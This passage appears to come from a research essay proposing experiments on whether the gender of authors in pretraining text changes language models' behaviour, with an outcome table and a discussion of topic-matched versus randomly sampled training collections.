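Researchers should choose the tests and define a meaningful difference before training begins. The tests could include how accurately each model predicts new text by men and by women, what gender it gives characters when none is stated, and whether its ratings of sexual harassment are closer to men's or women's. Existing comparisons of base models with annotators mostly used texts that men and women rated almost the same way. After testing the models, researchers should give them all identical post-training and repeat the tests.

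| Base models | After identical post-training | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | In this genre and at this size, authors' gender has little effect once topic and mentions are equal |
| Difference | No difference | Authors' gender affects pretraining, but this post-training hides the effect |
| Difference | Difference | Authors' gender affects what users see, at least on this test |
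| No difference | Difference | The first tests missed something that post-training brought out, or the result is chance and needs repeating |

Compared with models trained on women's writing, models trained on men's writing might predict men's text better but choose "he" no more often. That result would support the claim about style and count against the claim about the masculine default. Because the experiment would compare only men's and women's writing, it would provide no evidence about non-binary writers.

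### Does matching remove the effect it is meant to measure?

A critic could object that choice of topic is one of the main ways men's and women's writing differs. If women write more about childbirth and men more about football, matching the collections by topic removes this difference, and researchers could then wrongly conclude that authors' gender had little effect. In the invented example of technical and personal texts, matching by genre would remove the effect completely.

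Matching men's and women's writing by topic also selects unusual writers. To get equal amounts of text about childbirth, researchers would have to use a large share of what men have written about it and only a small share of what women have written. Much of the men's text might be by doctors, and few of the men would be writing from experience of giving birth. Equalising mentions of women causes a similar problem if women tend to write about women more than men do.

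The objection is right, but it is a reason to run a second experiment, not to abandon the first. In the second, researchers would draw random samples of men's and women's text from the same sources, without matching topics or mentions. The difference between the resulting models would be the total effect of changing the authors. If the routes simply add up, then

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect with topic and mentions matched} + \text{effect through topic and mentions}$$

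and subtracting the first experiment's result from the second's would give an estimate of the last term.

Which result matters more depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to license an archive written mostly by women would want the total effect, because licensing the archive adds its subjects along with the women's writing. The matched experiment is more relevant to someone who believes that men describe the same events from a masculine point of view. If nearly all of the effect came through topic and mentions, a developer could get most of the effect by adding text about the missing subjects, regardless of who wrote it.
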